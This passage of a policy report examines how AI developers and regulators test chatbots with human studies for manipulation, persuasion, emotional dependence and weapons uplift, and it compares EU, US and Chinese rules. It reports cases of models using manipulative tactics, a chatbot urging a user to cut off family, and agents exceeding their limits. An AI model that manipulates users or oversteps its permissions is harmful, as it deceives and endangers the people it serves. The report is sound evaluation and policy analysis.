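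Output tests are much more useful when a model does not attempt persuasion, because then it can't succeed at it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* measures such attempts. On clearly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade, while Gemini 3 Pro did worse than earlier Gemini models. Finding this difference did not require a human trial. Output tests also matter to anyone who thinks it is wrong for a chatbot to try to frighten or shame people into a decision, even if the attempt fails.

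### The release of Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. The human evidence the company published that month came from a smaller study, described in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Of the 610 participants, all in the UK, 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 read cards.

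The company wanted to know whether Gemini 3 Pro could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and so cause severe harm. It set a lower alert threshold to give warning before a model reached that level.

The automated and human tests gave different results. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when instructed only to help the user decide. But people who talked to the two models did not differ significantly in how much they changed their views or actions. Google DeepMind gave more weight to the human result because the critical level concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold. The model had not reached the critical level for any other risk either, so the company judged it acceptable to release. The company's *Gemini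 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the manipulation result in one row of a table.

The human study was therefore the main reason not to act on a worrying automated result, so its statistical power matters. Even with 421 people for each model, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 percentage points, such as 45% against 55%. Each measure of belief also applied to only some of the participants. The study gives reasonable evidence that the new model was not dramatically more persuasive, but it could have missed a moderate increase.

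Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's highest odds ratio for a change in belief was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and that this did not reach the alert threshold. The card does not state the threshold. A month later, the full paper included the ratio of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro in finance. The two figures come from different analyses and do not contradict each other, but outsiders cannot tell whether 4.76 would have set off the alert. Samadi, in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, argues that readers should be able to follow a company's reasoning from the task to the result, and from the result to the threshold. Here they can follow it only as far as the result.

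Most of the harms that build up between a user and a chatbot fall outside this process. The manipulation level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concerns deliberate misuse that could cause large-scale harm. The April 2026 version added a lower tier for risks that are significant without being severe, but did not extend it to manipulation, so a companion chatbot that slowly made its users dependent could pass every test in the framework.

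### Anthropic's trials on biological weapons

Anthropic has used human uplift studies to decide how strongly to protect a model. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which participants had up to two days for a written planning task related to biological weapons. Each group had only eight to ten people. The control group used the internet, and the others also had one of the two models with its safeguards removed. Outside graders scored the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%.

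Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold improvement in scores would add significant risk, and that the risk would stay acceptable if scores improved by no more than 2.8 times. Opus 4 improved scores by 2.53 times and Sonnet 4 by 1.70 times. Although both results were below 2.8, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out from this and other tests that the model needed them. Sonnet 4 kept the existing safeguards.

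This was a sensible way to use a very small trial. If one of the eight people in the control group had scored 40 points lower, the group's average would have fallen from 25% to 20%, and the ratio for Opus 4 would have risen from 2.53 to 3.15, above the limit. Treating 2.53 as a clear pass would have meant relying on luck, whereas unnecessary safeguards cost some money and block some legitimate requests. The trial could not show whether anyone could carry out their plan, and in the later laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better on the main measure than novices without it.

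Anthropic continued to use human trials after it introduced the stricter safeguards. In November 2025, its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model had helped participants in an expert trial more than earlier models had, but that the participants' work still contained critical errors. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's next threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Trials with novices provide little evidence about that threshold, and researchers find trials with expert teams the hardest to run.

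Outsiders can also find it hard to check the company's trials. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic as an example of a developer that leaves important details of its methods out of its published results for safety reasons. Some of that secrecy is justified, but Anthropic could publish how much one participant's score changes the ratio without revealing anything about biology.

### OpenAI, persuasion and emotional reliance

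OpenAI once included persuasion among the risks that could block a release. Under its original Preparedness Framework, it rated each model from low to critical on several risks, and would release only models that scored medium or lower after safeguards. In 2024, GPT-4o's highest rating was medium, for persuasion. OpenAI had tested the model's political articles and conversations against articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons.

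In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. The revised framework covers severe harms that are measurable and either immediate or irreversible, and the company decided that persuasion did not qualify. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who founded an organisation that detects political deepfakes, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive.

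OpenAI's reasons are partly convincing. Opinions can change back, and most of the AI's effect in the Oxford experiments faded over time. A single message is also less dangerous than a new pathogen. But a false belief can do irreversible damage before it fades, for example if someone votes or empties a savings account because of it. A ban on campaigning also depends on customers following it, while the framework could have delayed the model's release. Unlike OpenAI, xAI assesses harmful manipulation under its safety framework (*Grok 4.20 System Card*, 2026), as does Google DeepMind.

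In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad responses in sensitive conversations, including those in which a user's reliance on ChatGPT seemed to harm their relationships with other people. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about reliance, an updated GPT-5 was rated by an automated grader as behaving as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

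Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared responses from different models and found fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, whereas chance would have produced about 50% agreement if they had been choosing between two equally common labels. That is enough agreement to detect a large improvement, but a score of 97% seems more precise than the experts' agreement about what a good response is. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so neither score measures how often ChatGPT responds badly in ordinary use.

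These tests measure how a model tends to reply, not how its replies affect the user. A reply that encourages someone to see their friends is probably better than one that discourages it. But OpenAI would need to follow users to learn whether such replies make anyone less dependent on the chatbot. Although it did this kind of research in a month-long trial with the MIT Media Lab, its release test is the automated one, which it can repeat on every new model.

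### Release dates and study dates

Google DeepMind published the full manipulation studies on 26 March 2026, four months after it released Gemini 3 Pro. The full evidence about that model therefore came out about a month after the company released its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Companies release smaller products even faster. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists new or updated cards for five products, including video, image and audio models, between 26 August and 6 October 2026. Even if recruitment and analysis took no time, a four-week companionship study would barely fit into that period, and the eight-week laboratory trial would not fit. Studies of one short conversation can be fast enough, which helps to explain why companies have better evidence on persuasion than on dependence.

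Companies do not have to repeat every study for every release. Under its current framework, Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is substantially more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering it safe. The alert thresholds are meant to leave enough margin that no model reaches a critical level before the next regular assessment.

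This is a practical way to ration expensive studies, but it may work less well for manipulation than for weapons. The company decides whether a new version is substantially more capable by looking at its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. A version could become warmer, or remember more about its users, without scoring any higher on those benchmarks. In the month-long companionship trial, researchers changed how attached people became by altering one trait of the same underlying model. A change of that kind should lead to a new human study even if the model's benchmark scores have not improved.

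Companies can also publish the evidence too late for the public, even when they have it in time themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which critics said broke commitments it had made to governments. The Gemini 3 Pro card came out in the same month as the model, but in July 2026 Google DeepMind's page on frontier safety still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro summarizes the model's results and refers readers to the older report for more detail. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that readers learned little beyond the fact that the tests had taken place.

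### Who checks the company's work

In all of these cases, a company tested its own product, set the limit and decided whether the result was good enough. It had a financial interest in a reassuring result. That doesn't make the results wrong. Google DeepMind disclosed that Gemini 3 Pro had become more manipulative in one test, and later released the materials other researchers need to repeat its human studies. After the paper first appeared, it also corrected an error in its analysis of the tactics. But outsiders cannot tell which studies a company ran and chose not to publish.

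A company can also change its limits. The earlier model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did not, partly because the company had since revised its framework to reflect real-world harm more closely. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards as a precaution. Under the current framework, if a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may change the threshold. That can be reasonable, since an alert that every model triggers is not useful. To judge whether a new threshold is better or just more convenient for the company, outsiders would need to see the old and new thresholds and the reasons for the change.

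Outside testers sent an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few openly harmful responses. They chose their own methods but measured only the model's output. The report does not name the testers, and the AI Agent Index notes the same omission in Google's account of outside testing of the Gemini app. For biological risk, Google DeepMind considered early results from the independent laboratory trial of novices, but those participants had used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the model it was about to release.

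Outside evaluators may soon get closer access to AI companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to let third-party evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes external auditors. None of these promises commits a company to studying its users.

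Embedded evaluators could solve some problems that outside researchers cannot. They could start a human study while a model is still in training, confirm that the company set its threshold before it saw the results, and look for studies that it abandoned or left unpublished. They would need access to research on products as well as on weapons, since a company may learn more about user dependence from testing what keeps users coming back than from its safety evaluations. They would also need to be able to publish their disagreements without the company's approval, because otherwise the public would still have to trust the company's account of why it released the model.

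## Which laws and official codes already call for such evidence?

Some laws now require companies to explain their release decisions to a regulator or describe them publicly. Several major AI laws in the European Union, the United States and China require evidence that a trial with people could provide, though none explicitly requires a developer to run one. The EU also bans a form of manipulation that would be hard to prove without such a trial.

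### The EU's duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the most direct duty to evaluate. It covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Providers must evaluate such models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

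The quoted phrase is hard to apply to trials with people. Standards bodies have not produced a protocol for these trials, yet they are already part of the state of the art, as Google DeepMind's nine manipulation studies show.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to comply with the Act. The code is voluntary, but CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume that companies following it are compliant. Meta said it would not sign the code, and companies that do not sign have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

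The Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The chapter defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers. It singles out influence "through multi-turn interactions" and influence that people cannot detect. A static test of single messages would therefore miss part of the risk the Code describes.

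Emotional dependence is not on the list. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the chapter gives risks to public mental health as an example. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people can become attached to much weaker models. By the usual estimate, training the Llama model used in the month-long companionship trial took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the Act's threshold. A provider could therefore reasonably argue that dependence falls outside Article 55.

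### When would a provider need a trial with people?

The Code lists human uplift studies as one possible method, alongside others such as benchmarks, red teaming and simulations. Signatories must evaluate a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so they can apparently study what a model does without studying its effects on people.

This choice arguably has limits. Signatories must use evaluations that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research. An introductory clause allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. If a model refuses to manipulate anyone, even when skilled testers push it to, tests of its output might be enough. If it readily produces manipulative messages, those tests can't show how many people would change their minds, and the provider would need evidence from people. This seems the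 best reading of the Code, though it isn't an explicit rule.

The Code is clearer about the quality of evaluations, which must have internal and external validity and be reproducible by other researchers. Its examples of how to demonstrate internal validity include sample size and statistical power. On that basis, Anthropic's 2025 trial, with eight to ten people per group, would be hard to defend as the only evidence that a model was safe. But the Code does not specify a minimum sample size or the smallest effect that matters. Each provider sets its own risk levels, which must be measurable and include a safety margin.

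Evaluation teams must also have enough time, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Twenty business days would barely cover the daily conversations in the companionship trial and would leave no time for analysis.

Signatories must normally also have independent external evaluators test the model. The Code makes two exceptions, one of which is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The provider has to show that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from small differences, and that no known change in its behaviour makes it materially riskier. As with Google DeepMind's rule for reassessing new versions, the benchmarks may not show that a model has become more persuasive, so the provider might never notice if this happened by accident. A model released before the Code appeared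 can also serve as the reference, even if it never went through the full assessment.

The other exception applies if a provider searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. A provider that relies on this exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception could matter a great deal for trials with people, because too few teams can run them.

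After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This limit would help researchers who lack the bargaining power to protect their right to publish. The rules do not guarantee researchers a model snapshot for the length of a study, or access to users' conversations.

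The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, but they warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, requiring a human trial for every model would quickly become impractical.

### What the regulator sees

A signatory has to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the office believes it is acting in good faith. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, explains the methods, and provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office would learn little from five conversations about a trial with thousands, but it can ask for more.

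Providers generally update the report for their most capable models at least every six months. They must also update it if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of their tests. For example, if a later study found that trained users gained far more from a model than novices did, a provider that had tested only novices might have to revise its assessment.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. A provider could give the AI Office a thorough human study and tell everyone else only that the risk was acceptable.

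### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models itself and order corrective measures. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests concerned security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, and their recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had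 not published detailed summaries of their training data.

In September, the Commission was also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, asking how many had occurred, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

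These accounts of the requests mainly concern security and AI agents that exceeded their limits. None describes a request for a trial with people, although answers to the questions about external evaluations could include such evidence.

Several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to check the evaluation results that providers report. For a study with human participants, the AI Office could begin by having independent statisticians reanalyse the data, which would cost far less than repeating the study. The Act also allows the office to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. In principle, it could commission a university to run a trial, but the university would need participants and ethical approval as well as a secure computing environment.

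Emotional dependence may receive more attention later. At a November 2026 meeting, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions as a possible subject for future advice.

### The problem of proving manipulation

Article 5 of the Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. It covers any provider or user of an AI system within the Act's scope, so the provider of a small companion app can break it even if the app's model falls far below the threshold in Article 55. The ban has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

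To prove a breach of the main ban on manipulation, an authority must show that the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It must also show that the system aimed to materially distort people's behaviour, or did so, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must have made a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to cause it.

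An experiment can provide good evidence for most of these elements. Researchers can record the techniques and use a control group to estimate how many people would have made the same decision without them. But researchers cannot ethically expose participants to significant harm, so an authority cannot get direct experimental proof of that harm.

The wording "reasonably likely" means the authority doesn't have to wait until someone has suffered, but it still needs a convincing way to link the small effects that researchers can ethically measure to the serious harm that the law covers.

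In Google DeepMind's finance studies, 62% of the people who talked to a version of Gemini instructed to manipulate them invested their £1 bonus, compared with 60% of those who talked to a version instructed not to deceive anyone. This two-point difference could be due to chance. It still matters more for the ban than the larger difference between Gemini and the information cards, because the ban does not cover honest persuasion.

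Suppose manipulative tactics do make two more people in every hundred invest, and a chatbot uses them to promote a risky scheme to a million users. If people behaved the same way with their savings as with a £1 bonus, 20,000 more would invest. If a tenth of them lost money they could not afford to lose, the chatbot would have seriously harmed 2,000 people. That figure would fall to 500 if people were four times as resistant when their savings were at stake, and to zero if they ignored chatbots on important decisions. The trial can't show which estimate is right.

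Researchers could narrow the range by giving people different amounts to invest, such as £1, £10 and £50, and letting them keep whatever remained. If the effect stayed the same as the stakes rose, an effect on larger decisions would be more plausible. If it shrank quickly, the case for significant harm would be much weaker. However, people may take more risks with money from a researcher than with their own.

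### Could logs or incident reports fill the gap?

Records of real conversations can include decisions that are too dangerous to study in an experiment. They can show that a chatbot repeatedly urged someone to cut off their family, and sometimes that the person did so. But they don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, which an authority also has to prove.

The product tests that companies already run on live users could be better evidence, because they can combine a control group with real decisions. But the data may contain nothing about users' finances or health.

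Incident reports can establish that serious harm occurred. Under the Code, a provider of a model with systemic risk must report a death within ten days of learning that its model was, or probably was, involved. The deadline is 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) also describes two AI Office tools, one for complaints about AI systems that the office supervises and an anonymous one for whistleblowers. A whistleblower's report could be especially valuable if it revealed a study that a company had stopped or hidden.

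The number of reports is weak evidence of cause. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 1,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users will die by suicide in a year even if it has no effect on them. Some will have discussed their distress with it. Investigators would have to examine what the chatbot wrote, when it wrote it and what else was happening in the person's life.

An authority could establish a case of financial manipulation by combining several kinds of evidence. It might use the company's instructions to show that the company intended to manipulate users, a trial to show that the same tactics change people's choices, and complaints to show that users lost their savings. It would not need an experiment to show that losing savings is harmful.

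Emotional dependence would be harder to prove, since it may develop without any single decision that causes harm. The Act's separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances suits a lonely teenager's case better, because it does not require a manipulative technique. An introductory clause also recognises that harm can accumulate over time. But an authority would still need to show that the system distorted the teenager's behaviour and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Existing trials would help little, because they included only adults and the month-long companionship trial found no discernible effect on social or emotional health.

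### Duties to publish and duties to test in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information. Its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

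SB 53 requires testing only indirectly, by holding companies to what they promise in their frameworks. A company that promises human uplift studies must run them, but one that promises only automated tests can comply without recruiting any participants. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claimed a tiny trial had proved its model safe would therefore risk breaking the law as well as being wrong.

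SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a listed danger, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The definition would not cover a small harm spread across many people, such as a slight increase in loneliness among millions of users.

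New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Its main duties do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Other state laws concern outside checks. California's 2026 laws SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with independent assessment and AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers. An audit can make a company's claims more reliable, but it is not a new test. If a company's framework calls for a trial with ten people, an auditor could confirm that the trial took place without deciding whether ten were enough. Auditors of human studies would need the power to question the design and see the data.

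The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still, because nobody can enforce it in court. It covers internal controls, a board committee and external auditors. Under the accord, an auditor could examine any human studies a company had run.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, comes closer to addressing the harms that build up between a user and a chatbot. It covers operators of companion chatbots, broadly defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions that include customer service bots. Operators must publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

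From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how many times they referred users to crisis services. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, which is the law's clearest requirement about measurement.

Reporting under SB 243 will give the state useful information, but the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the chatbot is making them worse, or because the operator has become better at detecting distress. To tell these apart, the operator would need to know how accurately it detects distress and follow some users over time. The law does not require a trial or a measure of dependence.

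The law lets people harmed by a violation sue the operator. Lawsuits can also bring out evidence, since courts can order companies to hand over internal studies. *我们还是理性人吗？* (辛, 沈 and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report on American rules for AI companions, mentions cases against Character.AI and OpenAI. But lawsuits usually follow harm, so they are a poor substitute for testing before release.

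The US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The order could reveal existing studies but did not require new ones.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

American laws on AI companions mostly leave the relationship to the user and intervene in crises such as self-harm, according to 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. China instead regulates the relationship itself, through its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion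 and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the rules probably do not extend to providers based abroad.

Under the Measures, providers may not flatter or indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Providers also may not make it a goal of the service to replace human contact or encourage addiction. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI. Providers must also show every user a reminder after each two hours of continuous use.

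The rules for minors are stricter. Providers cannot offer them virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Providers must identify young users and switch them to a mode with time limits and parental controls. The ban on virtual partners applies whether or not a study has found harm, so the government does not have to wait for trials that would be unethical to run on children.

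Providers must carry out a security assessment when they launch a service or add human-like features, when new technology significantly changes the service, or when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They send the assessment report to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews these reports each year and can order a new assessment or inspect the provider. App stores must also check that a service has completed its assessment.

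The assessment covers training data, safety measures, complaints, the handling of users in crisis, and protection for minors and older people. It also includes the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. Providers have to detect excessive dependence, but the Measures do not define a level of dependence, name a questionnaire to measure it or require a comparison group.

Time spent with a chatbot is the easiest measure to collect, but it is a crude measure of dependence. Someone can spend three hours writing a story with a chatbot without becoming attached to it, while someone else may talk to it for ten minutes a night and feel unable to sleep without it. In the ChatGPT trial, heavier users reported more dependence, but this correlation doesn't give a time threshold for identifying dependence in an individual. A better assessment would add a short questionnaire on dependence,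 validated in Chinese, and check how well the provider's automated warnings matched people's answers.

Providers could also test whether the reminders work by randomly assigning some adults to a reminder every hour and others to one every two hours, then comparing the groups' later use, dependence and contact with friends. Both groups would receive at least as many reminders as the law requires.

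Chinese legal scholars have noticed some of these gaps. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise how the Measures define key concepts and identify vulnerable people. They propose considering users' mental state and testing risks in advance. Such tests could use simulated users before launch, followed by closely monitored studies of adult volunteers.

The Measures encourage providers to use a government-backed sandbox for innovation and safety testing, according to the full translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures also generally prohibit providers from giving users' conversation data to third parties without clear consent. This protects privacy, but it means outside researchers will usually need to recruit volunteers or have the data analyzed on the provider's own computers.

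Separate rules from spring 2026 cover the ethics of AI research and development. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a procedural safeguard alongside the Measures. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and some high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs expert review. Company research in the United States often faces no comparable requirement.

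The maximum fine under the Measures is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for a violation that endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. A good month-long trial could easily cost more. Regulators can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which is a much stronger reason to comply.

### The duties compared

In the table, "permitted" means that a provider can use tests with people to meet a duty to assess risk. "Useful" means that such tests could provide evidence, although the instrument does not list them as a method.

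| Instrument | Who is covered | What must be assessed | Tests with people | Who sees the results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks, including manipulation | Permitted, and listed in the Code | AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | In force, with until August 2027 for older models |
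| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and users of AI systems | No set assessment, but a ban on harmful manipulation | Useful | Authorities and courts, if there is a case | In force |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, mainly large ones | Catastrophic risks | Permitted | The public gets a summary, and the state gets some reports | In force |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Suicidal thoughts among users | Useful | State office and the public | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 |
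| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Severe risks | Permitted | State office and the public | Main duties start in January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, Illinois SB 315 | AI developers, assessors and auditors | Depends on the audit or assessment | Useful | Assessors and auditors | Enacted in 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls | Useful | External auditors | Voluntary |
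| China's human-like interaction rules | Providers of emotional AI services to the public | Safety measures, crisis handling, use and complaints | Useful | Provincial regulator | In force |

One good misuse study could serve several of these purposes. For example, a company could include a trial of AI help with biological weapons planning in its EU model report, summarise it under SB 53 and show the data to an auditor. A study of emotional dependence would have fewer uses. It would be most relevant to China's security assessment, but that assessment does not require such a study. Companies therefore have a stronger legal reason to fund research on weapons misuse than on how months of conversation affect their users.

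## Could testing be staged so that it fits release schedules and regulators' procedures?

A company that updates its chatbot every month can't run a four-week human study on every version. But it could run cheap tests on every version and study people only when it has reason to think an update will affect them differently. Parts of this approach already exist in proposals for AI and in the regulation of medical devices.

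### Five stages

A full scheme might look like this:

| Stage | When | What it can find | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static screening | Every version | Changes in single replies | Hours |
| Simulated conversations | Every version, in risky scenarios | Changes in behaviour over many turns | Days |
| Human study | When a trigger occurs | Effects on people, compared with a control group | Weeks or months |
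| Limited release | After the other tests | Effects in ordinary use | Weeks |
| Monitoring | As long as the product is available | Rare harms and gradual changes | Continuous |

Ibrahim and colleagues recommend controlled human studies for specific hypotheses, simulations for risky scenarios, and automated tests for behaviour that a human study has already linked to harm. An interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study suggested measuring effects while companies release products in phases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has tentatively suggested a similar sequence of tests for devices that use generative AI. The combination of stages in the table and the triggers and numbers in the companion chatbot example below are illustrative.

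The order of the stages matters more for some harms than for others. If a model might help someone build a biological weapon, the human study has to come before even a limited release, because one malicious user could be enough to cause the harm. Emotional dependence develops more slowly, so a company has a better chance of noticing and responding to it during a limited release.

Screening can also miss changes that nobody thought to measure. Developers could look for such changes by occasionally running a human study on a randomly chosen update that had set off no trigger.

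### What 15 people can reveal

Medical device manufacturers already test how people use their products. Under FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, they identify critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could cause serious harm. They then watch representative users attempt these tasks with the final design in realistic conditions. The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as patients and nurses. The international standard IEC 62366-1 describes a similar process, with small tests during design and a final evaluation of the finished product, but does not specify how many people to test.

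Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If 20% of users make a particular mistake, a group of 15 has a 96% chance of including at least one who does. The chance is 79% for a mistake that 10% of users make, and only 14% for one that 1% make. If nobody in the group makes a given mistake, as many as 18% of users could still plausibly make it.

Chatbot developers could learn a lot from such tests. In the trial of medical chatbots, more than half of the conversations the researchers read closely began with a message that left out important details. A usability test with 15 people would almost certainly have revealed this. But it would not have shown whether people made better decisions with a chatbot than without one, because usability tests usually have no control group. An hour of observation also cannot show whether someone will become dependent on a chatbot over several months.

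Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the FDA can order further studies of some devices after they go on sale. This surveillance can reveal problems too rare for a small test to find.

### Approving updates in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally needs FDA to review it again. For software that changes often, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

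A plan can't cover every change the manufacturer might want to make. In an earlier draft guidance for all kinds of devices, FDA wanted plans to include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer could verify and validate, according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. The final guidance for AI devices also covers when a change still requires a new application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

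For example, the maker of a therapy app might plan to retrain the part that detects suicidal messages. The plan could allow any new version that catches at least 95% of such messages in a fixed test set and wrongly flags no more than 5% of the others. Opening the app to teenagers would be a different kind of change, because the original evidence came from adults.

This is a good model for staged testing because the company and the regulator agree on the tests and limits before either knows the results. It works best when a test score is closely tied to the outcome that matters. A test can measure how well a system catches suicidal messages, but no one has shown that holding a system to a particular score on a test of warmth keeps users from becoming dependent on it.

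### FDA and AI therapy

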